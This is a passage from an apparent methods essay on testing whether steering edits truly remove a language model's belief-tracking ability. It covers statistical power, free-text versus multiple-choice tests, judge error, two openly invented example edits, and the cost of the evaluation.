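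Testing three controls does not require a stricter significance level, because the edit must pass all three. However, if each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, a harmless edit passes all three only 51% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about 93% power for each test, or 1,320 items if 10% of them change between right and wrong. Researchers do need to correct for repeated testing when they test several edits and would claim success if any one passed. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, includes routines for paired items, related items and repeated tests.

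The belief stories need fewer items. With 200 true-belief and 200 false-belief stories, the standard error of an AUC near 50% is about 2.9 points. A model that has completely lost the ability would stay below the 60% limit in all six formats about 80% of the time.

### Varying the wording and letting the model answer freely

The six formats could combine two wordings, "thinks" and "goes to", with three kinds of answer: the letters A and B, the letters X and Y, and the names of the milks. Even small changes in context can matter. In Ding and colleagues' study, steering Llama-2-7B-Chat on questions about hallucination gave a score of 0.78, but adding a role-playing introduction lowered the score to 0.67 at the same steering strength.

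The model should also answer some stories in its own words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers still evaluate steering mostly with multiple-choice questions, although these can disagree with open-ended tests. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama-2-7B-chat to accept changes to itself. When asked to authorise a more formal tone, the model chose "yes" if it was given options, but otherwise replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. This is only one example, but Gao and colleagues found disagreements for both refusal and sycophancy.

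Raj's experiment shows the same thing on a larger scale. A language model scored free-text answers from 0 to 4 for the behaviour being steered.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Not steered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

These vectors had passed multiple-choice selection, but only the sycophancy scores moved as intended in both directions. Raj did not check the scores against human ratings, and excluded 12 of 288 sets of answers because at least one answer in each never ended. Excluding those sets is reasonable when comparing the content of answers, but a removal test should count endless answers as damage.

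*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found more agreement between the two test formats. Vectors built from a difference of means did best on most datasets in both. The findings are compatible, because a method can outperform its rivals in both formats and still fail to produce a particular behaviour in one of them.

Models that can reason before answering need testing with reasoning switched on and off. Kaplan trained one such model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice. Even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers with reasoning on looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Similarly, an edited model might fail questions about what characters in a story believe when it answers immediately, but get them right when it first writes out who saw what.

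### Checking the judge

Free-text answers usually need an automatic judge. Kaplan argues that a judge's errors largely cancel when the same judge scores a model before and after a change. This holds only if the judge makes the same errors on both sets of answers, and it may not if the edit garbles the text. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that judges can mistake nonsense produced by strong steering for the target behaviour, for example by scoring it as hallucination.

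In a hypothetical example, an edited model answers 25% of questions correctly. A judge that marks 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong answers as correct would give it a score of 31%. If garbled text caused the judge to mark 30% of wrong answers as correct, the same model would score 46%.

People should rate a sample of answers from every condition without knowing which model wrote each one. Estimating a 10% error rate to within five percentage points takes about 140 wrong answers per condition. In Gao and colleagues' check, the judges' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.93, which is good overall agreement. But the sample averaged only 30 answers for each combination of model and behaviour, too few to rule out a problem in any one combination.

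Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, checked their judge without human ratings by having it choose between pairs of answers and by separately measuring how similar the steered answers were to those of a well-behaved model. Comparing pairs can expose an unstable scoring scale, but the judge may miss the same problems when comparing answers as when scoring them. Testing one reply per conversation may also not be enough, because in this study the text became less coherent over ten turns under constant steering towards compassion.

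### Two invented edits

Suppose two edits have gone through the first three stages. Each belief test uses 200 stories of each kind, and each control uses 1,320 items. For the three-state stories, the AUC comes from the logits for the pitcher's two earlier contents.

| Measure | Unedited model | Edit A (fails) | Edit B (passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-belief accuracy | 94% | 100% | 53% |
| False-belief accuracy | 92% | 7% | 48% |
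| Belief AUC across six formats | 96–98% | 95–98% | 48–53% |
| AUC on three-state stories | 95% | 93% | 51% |
| Lowest belief AUC among 20 comparison edits | – | 94% | 93% |
| Photograph stories, outdated and current | 81.0% | 54.6% | 80.1% |
| Questions about earlier contents | 82.0% | 37.5% | 81.6% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 79.0% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| Free answers, both stories right, reasoning off | 85% | 31% | 23% |
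| Free answers, both stories right, reasoning on | 93% | 74% | 26% |
| Stories needed to relearn | – | 40 | 4,600 |
| Stories needed by the distilled student | – | 60 | 5,000 |

Edit A biases the model toward reality but does not remove belief tracking. A researcher who tested only false-belief accuracy and arithmetic would wrongly report a selective success, because Edit A looks like the better removal on the first test and spares the second. At stage 4, the AUC shows that the model still ranks the stories almost as well as before. Scores also fall on photograph stories and questions about earlier contents, which shows that the bias is broad. At stage 5, reasoning overcomes much of this bias. The recovery test adds little, because the teacher's outputs still reveal belief tracking and the student learns almost as quickly as its teacher.

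Edit B leaves accuracy near chance on both kinds of story. Its highest AUC across the formats is 53%, with an upper bound of about 58%, and none of the comparison edits has nearly as strong an effect. If 10% of control items switched between right and wrong, the 90% interval around each change in accuracy extends 1.4 points either way. The largest measured fall is 0.9 points, on photographs, so the true fall could be as much as 2.3 points but not 3. When answering freely, the model solves about as many pairs as it would by guessing, with or without reasoning. The edited model needs 92% as many stories to relearn the skill as the student needs to learn it. The researcher should repeat that comparison with several random seeds and check that both models learn an unrelated skill equally fast.

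Edit B therefore passes for the tested formats and this kind of retraining. The photograph stories would probably be the hardest part of the test for a real edit to pass, since Sahin and colleagues found that models use much the same signal for outdated beliefs and outdated photographs. If an edit failed only on those stories, the researcher could claim to have removed a wider ability to track outdated information, but would have to test that claim on new stories.

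### Published recommendations

Pres and colleagues made an early attempt at a standard for evaluating steering. They recommended testing in open-ended contexts, considering the probabilities the model assigns as well as the text it produces, using scores that can be compared across behaviours, and including a baseline. Their method measures the probability of prewritten replies instead of scoring text the model generates. Reporting desired and undesired replies separately showed that a vector meant to make the model prefer short-term rewards had lowered the probability of both, which a single score for the difference would have hidden.

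Later work covers more of the design, but each proposal leaves a gap when the claim is about removal.

| Source | Main recommendation | Gap for a removal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Pres and colleagues | Open-ended contexts and a baseline | The baseline is the unsteered model, with no random comparison |
| Ding and colleagues | One fixed strength must pass tests of control, side effects and robustness | All tasks are multiple choice |
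| Gao and colleagues | Match the evidence to the claim, from a changed score to control of free text | The list has no entry for damage to unrelated abilities |
| Yang and colleagues | Measure many side effects at every strength | Some tests use a strength chosen on the evaluation data |
| Kaplan | Unchanged models, known doses and limits fixed in advance | The tests measure tendencies, not abilities |
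| Raj | Select under a limit on side effects, then test on new data | The limit covers only three benchmarks |

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of strength may make some results in their study of side effects optimistic. Gao and colleagues' list is the most useful starting point because it ties each claim to the evidence needed to support it. None of the six includes a recovery test, since they deal with steering or changes in behaviour, which don't require showing that an ability is permanently gone.

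### The objection that this costs too much

Few researchers have the budget for every stage, and Yang and colleagues ran their most expensive tests on only 50 of 500 concepts. The design above needs about 23,000 answers, including 8,000 from the comparison edits, and most are a single token long. Searching 288 settings with 400 stories each takes far more, about 115,000. *Sweep Less, Steer More* suggests ranking layers by how well the training examples separate there and testing only the top few. In Gemma-2-9B, the highest-ranked layers were usually at or near the best one. Trying nine strengths at three layers would reduce the search to about 11,000 answers. The distilled student and the human ratings would then be the largest costs.

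Running the quickest tests first saves work. Four hundred belief stories are enough to reject Edit A, and retraining on 50 stories would expose many cases where an edit only suppressed the capability. Only an edit that passes both tests needs the student, the large control tests and the human ratings.

A researcher who cannot run a fuller test can still make the narrower claim that the edit reduces the model's ability to distinguish true from false beliefs in one format. This requires 200 stories of each kind with the answers in both orders, the AUC before and after the edit, 20 comparison edits, and one control task of similar difficulty with its confidence interval. It doesn't require a judge, a student or proof that other abilities are unchanged. The paper should say that the edit "reduced" belief tracking on these stories and reserve "removed" for edits that have passed a recovery test.
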